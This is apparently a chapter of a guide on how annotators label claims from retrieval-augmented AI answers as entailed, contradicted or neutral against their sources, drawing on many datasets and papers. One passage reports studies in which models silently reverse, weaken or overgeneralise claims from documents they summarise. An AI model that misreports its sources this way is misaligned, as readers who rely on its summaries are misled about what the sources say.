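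The two tests usually give the same answer, but they help catch different mistakes. Looking for a way the claim could be false exposes added details, such as "late" in "late 1904". Putting "according to the article" before the claim reminds the annotator to judge it only by the article. The AIS guidelines also ask whether the source's author would accept the claim as an accurate representation, a question borrowed from the ethics handbook of the US broadcaster NPR.

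Annotators apply AIS in two stages. In the first, they see the response and any conversation before it, but not the source, and decide whether they can understand all of the response. If the user has just asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, "He was 25 years old" passes but "It was 25" fails. In the second stage, annotators see the source and decide whether it fully supports the whole response. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first. Annotators who can see it may forgive an unclear response, because the source supplies what the response left out.

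Nine trained annotators tested the method on four kinds of output, with five people judging each example. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed in the second stage, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two of the paper's authors acted as experts and labelled 50 examples from each of two tasks.

| Output | Pairs that agreed | Alpha among annotators | Alpha with experts |
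|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 89% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Conversational replies based on Wikipedia | 88% | 0.79 | – |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | – |

These figures are for a yes-or-no label on the whole response, so they don't measure how well people separate contradicted claims from neutral ones. Annotators agreed with each other more than with the experts, who were stricter. Most disagreements came from vague wording in the source or the response.

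Names were a common cause of disagreement. One question asked about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the source described a fund created by "mayer", with no first name. The annotators accepted the answer, but the experts didn't. In another case, three of five annotators rejected a claim about an award to Ann Veneman because the source called her only "she" and "veneman".

The generic hearer is an idealisation, and cases like these show its limits. Real annotators have different backgrounds and expertise, so different things seem obvious to them. Rashkin and colleagues had to add rules to their instructions, such as one on whether a surname is enough to identify someone. Such rules matter more for RAG systems, which often retrieve part of a page without the heading or opening sentence that gives the full name.

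### Paraphrase, arithmetic and joined facts

A claim rarely repeats its source word for word, so annotators need to know which inferences they may draw. The most common is paraphrase. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the article reports that a company will "pick, pack, ship, and provide customer service" for certain products, and the claim is that the company handles fulfilment logistics. The article entails the claim because fulfilment logistics consists of this kind of work. Annotators may use their knowledge of what words mean, which Ding and colleagues don't count as outside knowledge.

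Some paraphrases change the meaning. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, has an error type called "nuanced meaning shift" for cases such as rewriting "make a recommendation" as "make a request". The phrases are close in meaning, but a committee can recommend a change without requesting one.

Annotators may also do arithmetic. If a source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album as November 1968, it entails that he was 25 at the time, since his birthday that year had passed. Annotators may also use a source's date to interpret relative dates. If a page dated August 1, 2024 gives "today's" share price, it supports a claim about the price on August 1 but not on August 8.

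A claim can depend on more than a correct sum. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The total is 558, but the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes also depends on knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three times are for the cinema versions.

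Annotators should check what each number measures as well as whether it appears in the source. A model describing a table of baseball player Manny Trillo's career said he had 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases. Both numbers are in the table, but 1,780 is how many games he played and 1,562 is how many hits he had.

A claim may also combine facts from separate passages. One VeriGray document reports that Eugene was chosen to host the 2021 athletics world championships, and that Osaka, which hosted in 2007, also got the event without a bidding process. A summary states that "this is not the first time" the championships have been awarded without bidding. No sentence in the document states this, but it follows from the two dates and the word "also".

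Ding and colleagues call this implicit support. Their definitions for a sentence *s* and a document *D* are:

- *s* is Explicitly-Supported if *D* ⊨ *s* and every event, relation or state in *s* has an equivalent in *D*;
- *s* is Implicitly-Supported if *D* ⊨ *s* but at least one event, relation or state in *s* has no equivalent in *D*.

Support can be explicit even when it comes from separate passages. Another summary mentions in one sentence that a Su-24 jet was shot down on November 24 and that investigators opened its "black box" in Moscow on Friday. The support is explicit because the document states both facts, though in different places.

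In VeriGray, 61% of sentences have explicit support and 13% have implicit support, so more than one in six supported sentences depends on an inference. Ding and colleagues suggest leaving the explicit cases, which are easier, to automatic checkers so that people have more time for the rest. Sentences that need facts from outside the document require a separate rule.

Joining passages leads to errors when they are about different things. One golf report describes "a day which saw five hole-in-ones, levelling the record from 2002", and says Camilo Villegas made two of them. A summary says Villegas tied the record "by scoring two holes-in-one". The record was for the five made by all the players that day, so Ding and colleagues label the summary's sentence Fabricated.

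Chen and colleagues give a similar example from Olympic water polo. One passage reports that the United States beat Hungary 5–4. Another breaks off after reporting that the Americans scored on 3 of their extra-player shots, which a team takes while its opponents are a player short. One answer gave the figure as 3 of 5 attempts. The 5 in the context is the number of goals the Americans scored in the match, and nothing in the context gives the number of extra-player attempts.

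### Claims that are stronger than the source

Overstatements are easy to mislabel as entailed because nearly every word matches the source. The invented examples below show five kinds. In each, the claim is neutral if the context contains nothing else.

| Source | Claim | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the patients had headaches. | The patients had headaches. | Most of the patients had none. |
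| The drug may lower blood pressure. | The drug lowers blood pressure. | Further trials find no effect. |
| People who drank more coffee slept less. | Coffee made people sleep less. | People who slept badly drank coffee to stay awake. |
| The drug worked in adults under 65. | The drug works in adults. | It fails in older adults. |
| The manufacturer said that the drug is safe. | The drug is safe. | The manufacturer is wrong. |

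The claim about headaches doesn't contain the word "all", but most readers would take it to mean all or nearly all of the patients. A change of tense can also stop a claim from being entailed. If a company "is building" a factory, it doesn't follow that it "has built" one. *TofuEval* has a separate error type for mismatches of tense, aspect and modality (words such as "may" and "must").

Summaries of research often drop the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models are now old, but the result is a good reason to check whether a claim is broader than its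 evidence.

An entailed claim can be weaker than its source. "All the patients recovered" entails "some of the patients recovered", and "the drug lowers blood pressure" entails "the drug may lower blood pressure". Ding and colleagues instruct automatic checkers to accept wording that is weaker or less certain than the document's, but to treat stronger or more certain wording as fabricated.

But removing words doesn't always make a claim weaker. "A patient over 65 recovered" entails "a patient recovered", but "no patient over 65 recovered" does not entail "no patient recovered". So it is safer to check whether the claim could be false while the source is true than to check whether the claim adds anything.

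### Reported speech

When a source reports what someone said, a model may repeat the statement without attributing it to the speaker. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on questions about news articles, legal documents and academic papers on efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were descriptions of the documents that the text didn't support, or attributed opinions restated as facts, rather than invented names or numbers. One response presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers.

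With 40 responses and one annotator, the study gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. But it helps explain why annotators miss such errors. Hagar and colleagues consider them harder to spot than a wrong name or date because they sound plausible. Vague attribution, as in "TikTok is seen as dangerous", doesn't solve the problem because it still leaves out who sees it that way.

If the claim keeps the speaker, as in "a senator said that TikTok is dangerous", the annotator only has to check that the source reports the senator saying so. Whether TikTok is dangerous doesn't matter. If the claim leaves the speaker out, the label depends on the guidelines. *TofuEval* treats an opinion stated as fact as an error. Ding and colleagues make the answer depend on whether the document identifies the source:

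- If a quotation or citation has a clear source, annotators treat it as reliable, and a summary may state its content as fact.
- If the source is anonymous, annotators treat the content as uncertain, and a summary that doesn't convey the uncertainty is unsupported.

Ding and colleagues based the rule on how people read academic papers, where a citation is normally enough to support a statement. It works well for routine facts. If an article gives a town's population "according to the census", few readers would object to a summary that leaves out the census.

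Ding and colleagues' rule works less well for disputes. In one of their documents, Turkey says a jet ignored warnings to leave its airspace, and Russia says the jet was in Syrian airspace when it was shot down. Both governments are named, so the rule would let a summary present either account as fact. A safer rule is to accept a claim without its speaker only if the source's writer treats the statement as true, for example by relying on it later. The guidelines should state which rule the team has chosen, since the claim that TikTok is dangerous would be entailed under Ding and colleagues' rule and an error under *TofuEval*'s.

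### When the source is wrong

A claim that matches a mistaken source still counts as entailed, as it does in TRIVIA+. Rashkin and colleagues also tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. They leave that question to a separate task.

There are two reasons for the rule. First, the label is meant to show what the model did with its documents. If annotators rejected claims because the documents were wrong, the score would combine the model's errors with those of its sources, and a developer couldn't tell which to fix. Second, annotators would correct only the mistakes they recognised, so a doctor and a historian would label the same response differently.

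The same reasoning applies when a model silently corrects its source. The response then contradicts the context, even if the correction is true. An annotator who accepts a correction because they agree with it would hide the fact that the response misreports its source.

Models make such changes fairly often. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim. One version agreed with what models believe, and the other conflicted with it. They asked models to summarise both and measured how often each summary reported the claim faithfully. Every model tested was less faithful to the conflicting version, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the prompt simply asked for a summary. On safety-related topics, one version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without warning 46.9% of the time.

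Zahraei and colleagues accept a summary that reports the source's claim accurately and then adds a separate disclaimer. This is harder to handle when annotators label one claim at a time, because the source entails the reported claim but doesn't support the disclaimer, which is also a claim. A team should decide beforehand whether to leave disclaimers out of the count. Otherwise, a model that adds a disclaimer will score worse than one that only repeats the source's mistake.

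They also count a summary as unfaithful when it weakens a claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". This standard differs from entailment. The weaker claim follows from the source, so "entailed" is still the right label for it, but a response full of such claims would give a false impression of how confident the source was. Labels on individual claims can't show this.

### Choosing a strict or a lenient standard

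Even with these rules, annotators have to decide how obvious an inference must be. The AIS definition does not specify the level of confidence required, but Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to be strict and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys.

A strict standard rejects some claims that most readers would accept, such as the one about Ann Veneman's award. Counting only explicit support would also lower the share of supported sentences in VeriGray from 74% to 61%. Developers would then spend time on responses with nothing wrong with them and might be tempted to make their models copy more. In the AIS study, annotators judged 99.4% of the understandable summaries to be fully attributable when the system copied sentences from the source, compared with 87.2% when it wrote its own. Some of that gap reflects real errors, but copying is also the easiest way to satisfy a strict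 annotator.

A lenient standard avoids many of these false alarms but leads annotators to accept more overstatements. It may also make labels less consistent, because annotators differ in what they will assume. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu et al., 2026) describes a protocol for judging answers from a RAG system in which annotators accept paraphrases but rely on the most literal evidence in ambiguous cases. Two independent annotators gave the same label to at least 95% of the statements in each of three document collections. This is only weak evidence for the literal rule, because nearly all the statements were supported and the annotators would have agreed on most of them anyway.

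A reasonable compromise is to accept a paraphrase, a calculation or a combination of facts as entailed if annotators can write out each step from the marked text. They should not label the claim entailed if any step adds certainty, widens the scope or turns a correlation into a cause.

Writing out the steps for every claim would take a lot of time. In the AIS pilot, annotators had to justify each decision in writing and took an average of 375 seconds per conversational answer. The main study did not require written justifications, and the average was 137 seconds at the start and 73 by the end. Practice accounts for part of the overall drop. A team could require written steps during training, and afterwards only for claims with implicit support.

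The right standard also depends on how serious a mistake would be. In a summary of medical advice, a missed condition could harm a patient, while a false alarm only means that someone has to reread the source. Chen and colleagues resolve ties strictly, so an annotator who finds Supported and Not Mentioned equally suitable must choose Not Mentioned. This makes the Supported label more trustworthy but raises the measured hallucination rate.

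## Deciding whether the context contradicts a claim

A context can contradict a claim only if both are about the same person, event and time. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced SNLI, gives the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if two boats sank, because both sentences could then be true. The label therefore depends on whether the two sinkings are assumed to be the same, which neither sentence states.

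Making the same assumption about shared events for every pair doesn't work. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost the only contradictions are between sweeping statements, such as "no boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic". If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event fits both descriptions.

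Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph. Workers read the caption of a photo they couldn't see and wrote three more captions for it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. If the caption describes two dogs running through a field, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false, because the same dogs can't be doing both. When five people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, agreement was highest for contradiction (kappa 0.77), followed by entailment (0.72) and neutral (0.60).

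MultiNLI has no photos to fix the scene, and some of its texts, such as government documents, are abstract. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that the dataset's creators expected this to cause trouble and were surprised to find that it was not a major issue. Their annotators seem to have assumed, without much prompting, that both sentences were about the same thing. People don't always assume this. One set of test pairs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes a night-time scene of a busy brick road in England paired with the same scene in Canada. Two annotators chose contradiction and one chose neutral.

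### When the retrieved text is about something else

In RAG it is usually safe to assume that the claim and the context refer to the same things, since the model wrote its claims from the retrieved passages. But retrieval also brings back pages about namesakes, earlier years and similar products. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya et al., 2025) calls this assumption "reference determinacy" and tests what happens when it fails. In one of its examples, from SNLI, the first sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five SNLI annotators chose contradiction, though someone who read the two sentences in separate documents would have no reason to connect them.

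To build the RefNLI test set, the team took claims from FEVER and a similar dataset, VitaminC, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. They ran an NLI model on every sentence and looked for sentences from the wrong Wikipedia page that the model had still labelled as entailing or contradicting the claim. They then labelled a random sample of 1,143 such pairs by hand. Only 66 were contradictions and 37 were entailments, while 905 were neutral. The other 135 were ambiguous, meaning the label depended on a reference nobody could resolve.

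In one ambiguous pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the sentence says that "he" made his in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the sentence contradicts the claim. But an unclear reference doesn't always affect the label. The claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal is neutral against a sentence about deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place, because coal is not a rare-earth element and the sentence has no bearing on the claim wherever the deposits are.

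The team trained a language model, T5, on different NLI datasets and compared it with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which saw eight worked examples.

| Checker | "Contradicted" labels that were correct | Real contradictions found | Neutral pairs labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on SNLI | 8% | 94% | 22% |
| T5 trained on MultiNLI | 11% | 94% | 42% |
| T5 trained on five datasets | 16% | 92% | 54% |
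| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 37% | 59% | 90% |

The version trained on all five datasets found 61 of the 66 contradictions, but it also called more than 300 other pairs contradicted. A checker would do better on ordinary retrieved text, because another model had already given every pair in this test a suspect label. The models are also old (the section on models as labellers covers checkers that call neutral claims contradicted). Still, the pattern fits the explanation that the models learned to assume both texts in a pair were about the same subject. When Chen, Malaviya and colleagues removed training pairs whose texts had few words in common, the share of "contradicted" labels that were correct rose, but only from 16% to 20%.

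They also looked for the same problem in people, using ChaosNLI, in which 100 workers relabelled each of a set of SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. The workers had no instructions on whether to assume that the two sentences in a pair shared a subject. In samples of 500 pairs from each source, they found an ambiguous reference in nearly half. They then measured the correlation between the votes for any two labels, treating a value near −1 as a sign that people separate those labels cleanly. On the SNLI pairs, the correlation was −0.73 between entailment and contradiction, −0.63 between entailment and neutral, and only −0.08 between contradiction and neutral.

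People seem to separate contradicted from neutral less clearly than other pairs of labels, and unclear references are plausibly part of the reason. The statistics on unclear references are shaky, however. According to the paper's text, people separate the two labels better when the reference is clear, but its table shows the reverse, with −0.23 for the clear SNLI pairs and −0.61 for the ambiguous ones. The rows may be swapped.

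### Settling the reference before comparing

An annotator should decide whether the context and the claim are about the same thing before looking for a contradiction. If they describe events, it helps to consider how often such events happen. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning's *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts* describes pairs of texts that misled a contradiction-detection program. In one pair, the first text reports that five Iraqi soldiers died in a bombing near Beiji on a Friday, and the second that three died in an attack near Adhaim on a Saturday. Attacks were so frequent then that these were almost certainly separate events. But if one text says Princess Diana died in Paris and another places the fatal car accident in London, they conflict, because she could die only once.

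The user's question often shows whether the claim and the passage are about the same subject. If someone asks when the Battle of Gettysburg took place and the passage describes that battle, an answer of "1862" is about the same battle even if it doesn't repeat the name. When the question doesn't help, a reasonable default is to assume that the model was writing about the subject of its passages, and to drop the assumption if something other than the disputed detail suggests two subjects. A different birth year alone could be the model's mistake, but if the profession and country differ too, that suggests the retriever found someone else with the same name.

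For hard cases, the RefNLI guidelines suggest imagining that a language model wrote the claim and asking whether the evidence would justify telling the user that it is false. They also advise against matching people by surname alone. If it is still unclear whether the claim and the context refer to the same person or thing, and only three labels are available, "neutral" is the right one because the context hasn't ruled the claim out.

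### Kinds of contradiction

De Marneffe and her colleagues call two texts contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. This mirrors the looser test for entailment, so the annotator now asks whether the claim could be *true* while the context is true. If the annotator can describe a realistic situation in which both are true, the claim is not contradicted.

Most of the examples below are shortened from their paper. The antonyms come from the 2008 entailment challenge and the dates from the Gettysburg passage.

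| Source of the conflict | Context | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Fernandez, of FEMA, was on the scene. | Fernandez doesn't work for FEMA. |
| Antonyms | Falling food prices lowered inflation. | Food prices are on the increase. |
| Numbers and dates | The battle was fought on July 1–3, 1863. | The battle was fought in 1862. |
| Swapped roles | Santer succeeded Delors. | Delors succeeded Santer. |
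| Verbs that imply an outcome | Bill forgot to take his wallet. | Bill took his wallet. |
| Permission or possibility | The court may allow the winning party attorney fees. | The winning party may not recover attorney fees. |
| World knowledge | Microsoft Israel, one of the company's first foreign branches, was founded in 1989. | Microsoft was established in 1989. |

The first three kinds are usually visible in the wording. They made up more than half of the 131 contradictory pairs that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from real texts. The others are easier to miss. A tired annotator is especially likely to miss swapped roles, because every name and verb in the claim matches the source and only the order is wrong.

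Negative words are an unreliable sign of contradiction. "Bill forgot to take his wallet" contradicts the claim that he took it, even though it has no "not". "Bill did not forget to take his wallet" contains "not" but agrees with the claim. Whether the two attorney-fees texts conflict depends on what "may not" means. If it means that the winning party is not allowed to recover fees, they conflict. If it means that the party might fail to recover them, they are compatible, because a court that may award fees may also decline to.

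The Microsoft pair is the weakest in the table. To see a conflict, a reader has to know that a company exists before its foreign branches do, and find it implausible that a new firm would open several abroad in its first year. A strict annotator could call the claim neutral. Many annotators will also know that Microsoft dates from 1975, but they have to set that date aside because using it would replace the context with a better source. They can still use general knowledge about companies to connect the context to the claim.

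Some mismatches only look like contradictions. The program described in the paper wrongly labelled a claim that Nike's US orders rose 12% as contradicting a report that its profit grew 32%, although the figures measure different things. In the designers' development data, sentences with the same verb and subject but different objects, or the same verb and object but different subjects, contradicted each other only 55% of the time. For example, "Ana bought a car" and "Ana bought a house" can both be true.

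### When two values exclude each other

Two different values for the same property conflict only when that property can have just one value. *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) compares four sentences about Mozart. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Vienna" conflict, but "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" don't. The two pairs have the same grammar, but a person has only one birthplace and can visit many cities.

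Relations like "was born in" are called functional, because each subject has exactly one value. Formally, a relation *R* is functional if, for every *x*, *y*₁ and *y*₂,

$$R(x, y_1) \land R(x, y_2) \Rightarrow y_1 = y_2$$

The contradiction about Mozart's birthplace depends on background knowledge as well as the two sentences. With *E* again standing for knowledge beyond the document, *D* and *E* together entail ¬*c*, although *D* alone does not. Here *E* says that both sentences mean the same Mozart, that people have one birthplace, and that Salzburg and Vienna are separate places. If any of these is false, there is no contradiction. "Born in Salzburg" is compatible with "born in Austria", because Salzburg is in Austria, and with "born in 1756", because a person has both a place and a year of birth. "Died of renal failure" is compatible with "died of kidney failure", because both phrases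 name the same cause.

Such false alarms can greatly outnumber real conflicts. Ritter and colleagues took statements that a program had extracted from 117 million web pages and looked at 20 relations that seemed to allow only one value per subject, such as "was born in" and "was founded by". They checked 8,844 pairs that had the same subject and relation but different values. Only 110 (1.2%) were genuine contradictions. Of the false alarms that their own detector still raised, about half came from names shared by different people or things, a third from places inside other places, and most of the rest from synonyms. Real conflicts should be much more common in RAG, where the claim was written from the context, but false alarms have the same causes.

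For numbers and dates, it helps to think in ranges, which is also how de Marneffe's program handled them. Let *I*<sub>D</sub> be the range of values that the context allows and *I*<sub>c</sub> the range that the claim allows. If both describe the same quantity at the same time:

- the claim is entailed if *I*<sub>D</sub> lies wholly inside *I*<sub>c</sub>;
- it is contradicted if the ranges don't overlap;
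- it is neutral if they overlap but *I*<sub>D</sub> extends beyond *I*<sub>c</sub>.

The table applies the test to some invented examples.

| Context | Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire destroyed 78 homes. | The fire destroyed more than 50 homes. | Entailed | 78 is more than 50. |
| The fire destroyed more than 50 homes. | The fire destroyed 78 homes. | Neutral | The number could be 78, 60 or 200. |
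| The fire destroyed more than 50 homes. | The fire destroyed 28 homes. | Contradicted | 28 is outside the range. |
| The firm had 400 staff in 2020. | The firm had 450 staff in 2023. | Neutral | The dates differ. |
| The bridge opened in the 1930s. | The bridge opened in 1937. | Neutral | The claim is more precise. |
| The bridge opened in the 1930s. | The bridge opened in 1941. | Contradicted | A bridge has one original opening. |

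Even specialists can get this wrong. de Marneffe and colleagues illustrate conflicting death tolls with two reports on a strike in Qana, one giving more than 50 civilians killed and the other 78 people confirmed dead "thus far", but these are compatible by the range test. Even a count of 28 confirmed dead "thus far" would not strictly conflict with a total above 50, because a running count only sets a minimum. Tolls also rise over time, so different figures from Monday and Wednesday can both be right.

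A plain number may mean "exactly" or "at least". In the Hugging Face pairs, all three annotators labelled "A man stands near two women" and "A man stands near ten women" a contradiction, although a man near ten women is also near two. They took "two" to mean exactly two, as most readers of a description would. In a rule, a number often means "at least". If a form needs two signatures, a claim that someone submitted it with three doesn't contradict the rule.

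A list contradicts a claim that someone else belongs on it if the wording implies that the list is complete. If an article says "the members of the committee were Ahmed, Brown and Costa", it contradicts the claim that Diaz was a member. If it says the committee "included" those three, the claim about Diaz is neutral.

### A share price with the wrong date

In the annotation guidelines for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues discuss an answer that gives Bank of America's share price "today, August 08, 2024" as $39.53. The source is a page timestamped August 1, 2024 that gives $39.53 as that day's price. Chen and colleagues give the expected label as Contradicted, citing the page's date.

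There are some reasons to label the claim contradicted. The model attached a figure from its source to a different date, which looks like the mistake of moving Gettysburg to 1862. A developer would probably want to know that the model had misread a page, and "neutral" might lead them to think it had made up a number. The claim is also unlikely to be true, since share prices rarely return to the same cent a week later. Under the looser test, a very unlikely claim falls below the lower threshold and counts as contradicted.

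But a share has a separate price each day, whereas a battle happens once. The price could be $39.53 on both August 1 and August 8. Nothing on the page rules that out, so *D* ⊭ ¬*c*, and the claim is neutral under the definition of the labels. The word "today" creates no conflict either, because it means August 1 on the page and August 8 in the answer.

The argument from probability would also label far too many claims as contradicted. Almost any exact figure is improbable before someone looks it up, so under this argument a report that gave no number would contradict the claim that the fire destroyed exactly 78 homes. The label should depend on whether the context provides evidence against the claim. Here, if anything, the context supports the claim, because knowing that the price was $39.53 a week earlier makes $39.53 a slightly better guess than it would be otherwise.

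A developer can't tell from the label how the mistake happened. The model may have misread the date, or the retriever may have supplied an old page to a model that was told to answer for August 8. A note beside the label would be more useful than stretching the meaning of "contradicted".

Neutral is therefore the better label. The page would contradict the claim "The page gives $39.53 as the price on August 8", because that claim is about the page itself. Some borderline labels like this may come from TRIVIA+'s rule for ties, which requires annotators to put Contradicted first when several labels seem equally suitable. The choice between Neutral and Contradicted doesn't affect the share of unfaithful answers in TRIVIA+, because both labels count as unfaithful. But it matters to anyone using the dataset to study contradictions, since some of its "Contradicted" sentences may only be misdated.

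### When retrieved passages disagree

So far the context has been consistent. Ding and colleagues could remove self-contradictory documents from VeriGray before annotation, but a RAG system has to work with whatever it retrieves, and logic alone gives no usable label when the passages conflict. Suppose a user asks about a museum's opening days and the system finds two pages:

- a travel blog from March 2023, which reports that the museum is closed on Mondays;
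- the museum's own website from May 2024, which reports that it is open every day.

The model answers, "The museum is closed on Mondays." Three published approaches lead to three results.

| Approach | Result for the claim |
|---|---|
| RefChecker: one supporting passage is enough | Entailed |
| TRIVIA+: weigh the passages against each other | Contradicted |
| AmbiFC: record the evidence on both sides | Supported by one passage and refuted by the other |

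RefChecker's rule makes sense when the other passages don't mention the claim. Most passages don't mention most claims, so requiring support from all of them would make nearly every claim neutral. The rule also suits automatic checkers that can process only a little text at a time. Hu and colleagues split long references into pieces of about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for their smaller checkers, then combined the results. The rule works poorly when one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it. A model's answer can then follow either passage, even an outdated one, and still get a perfect score.

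Chen and colleagues tell TRIVIA+ annotators to resolve such conflicts by considering where the information comes from, how recent it is, and how much expertise or authority the source has. In the museum example, all of these favour the website. But recency differs from authority because the dates in the context may show that the sources never conflicted. The museum could have closed on Mondays in 2023 and changed its hours later. The claim is in the present tense, so the newer page is the relevant one.

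Authority is harder to justify, because annotators have to bring in their own views about which sources to trust. Two annotators who trust different newspapers could give the same claim opposite labels. Authority is also hard to reconcile with TRIVIA+'s rule for a source that is clearly wrong. The annotator must accept a mistake in a single passage, but has to work out which passage is right if a second one disagrees.

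Some conflicts cannot be settled by date or authority. De Marneffe and colleagues quote two reports about Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead at Stockwell station in 2005. In one, eyewitnesses said he had jumped over the turnstile in a padded jacket. In the other, leaked documents suggested he had walked in casually in a light denim jacket. Both can be accurate as reports, since each describes what someone else said. A response that states either version as fact omits the other, which the system also found. De Marneffe and colleagues argue that a system should retrieve both passages and tell the user that they differ.

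AmbiFC, a dataset for checking ambiguous claims, keeps that information by recording supporting and refuting evidence side by side. (Some of its claims are also underspecified, which is covered in the section on disagreement.) This takes more work because annotators have to judge each relevant passage separately, and a team that needs a single score still has to combine the results. But the team can apply either of the other rules later, and it keeps a record of the disagreement, which it couldn't recover from a single "entailed" or "contradicted" label.

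For a new project, the best approach is to label the claim against each passage that mentions the subject, use dates to resolve conflicts that are only changes over time, and mark the rest as conflicting. The claim "The sources disagree about whether the museum opens on Mondays" is then entailed, so a model that writes it gets credit for reporting both pages accurately.

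## Deciding when a claim is neutral, and how much outside knowledge to allow

An annotator can justify the labels "entailed" and "contradicted" by pointing to a sentence in the context. "Neutral" means that no part of the context settles the claim, which the annotator can know only after reading everything that might be relevant. Anyone who checks the label has to read it all again.

Labelling claims against long contexts is slow. The median context in TRIVIA+ is 2,800 characters long, but the longest is 94,000, which takes about an hour to read. Even after training, annotators working alone were right only about 77% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the contexts were long. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time.

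Even a low error rate on entailed claims can make many neutral labels wrong, because entailed claims usually far outnumber neutral ones. Suppose that 74% of claims are entailed and 21% are neutral, roughly the shares in VeriGray, and that annotators overlook the supporting passage for one entailed claim in twenty. They then mislabel another 3.7% of all claims as neutral, and 15% of the neutral labels are wrong. A safeguard that takes fairly little work is to have a second person look for support for only the claims labelled neutral, which are about a quarter of the total.

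In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays against the patients' notes. Each statement received labels from three clinicians, who chose between Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

Not Addressed was also an unreliable label. For short claims from summaries written by a language model, agreement was 88.5% overall but 31.1% among claims that at least one clinician had labelled Not Addressed. The second figure is bound to be lower, because that group includes every dispute about the label. But a two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, so all three clinicians must rarely have agreed that the notes did not address a claim. For claims from summaries written by hospital doctors, the equivalent figure was higher, at 45.7%. Those doctors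 had also talked to patients and seen notes that the dataset lacks, so more of their claims were probably missing from the record.

Software that finds relevant passages saves time, but a neutral label then applies only to the passages it retrieved. VeriFact's automatic checker compares each statement only with the facts retrieved for it, so a statement labelled Not Addressed may still be addressed elsewhere in the record.

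Retrieval can also cut a passage short. In the water polo example from TRIVIA+, the text breaks off just before the number of extra-player attempts, and the answer gives that number as 5. Chen and colleagues label that claim Not Mentioned.

The original article may well give the same number further on, in which case the answer is true and the model either memorized the article in training or guessed correctly. The label is the same in every case because it describes only the text the model received. A developer who sees it should check whether the system is cutting pages in the wrong place before looking for a fault in the model.

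### What ends up under neutral

Neutral claims have little in common except that the context doesn't settle whether they are true. The table below shows four kinds. The restaurant example comes from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, and the university example from Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*. The other two examples appeared earlier.

| Kind | Context | Claim |
|---|---|---|
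| Invented detail | A review praises a restaurant's happy hour. | Happy hour is daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |
| True addition | The Gettysburg passage, which has no casualty count | The battle resulted in over 50,000 casualties. |
| Guess | 23% of a university's students are minorities, and its international students come from 90 nations. | The university has a diverse student body. |
| Off-topic passage | An encyclopedia article on the letter thorn | Paul was the apostle with a thorn in his side. |

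A claim may be neutral because retrieval failed and returned an off-topic passage, or because the model made up a detail. It may also be a guess, which may be just what a reader wanted from a summary. A true addition does no harm in itself, but a reader can't tell it from an invention without looking it up.

The kinds also overlap. Niu and colleagues divide baseless information into "evident" and "subtle", with "subtle" meant for inferred details and common assumptions. They label the happy-hour times "subtle", although nobody could infer exact times from a review that only praises the happy hour.

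True additions can make up a large part of a hallucination count. Niu and colleagues count additions to the source as hallucinations even when they are true, but flag any that may be true as *implicit_true*. The flag is on 1,928 of the 14,289 stretches of text that their annotators marked as hallucinated, or 13.5%. The share is about 29% in answers to questions, 10% in descriptions of businesses and 8% in news summaries.

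The effect was larger still in a test by Valjakka and colleagues, where a language model applying a faithfulness rule flagged 52.9% of the answers that people had judged factually correct. After the team removed elaborations from the answers, the model flagged 23.2%.

*Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) uses the *implicit_true* flag well. Its main analysis of 900 RAGTruth responses treats flagged text as unsupported, and a second analysis excludes it. Reporting both is an easy way to show how much a result depends on true additions.

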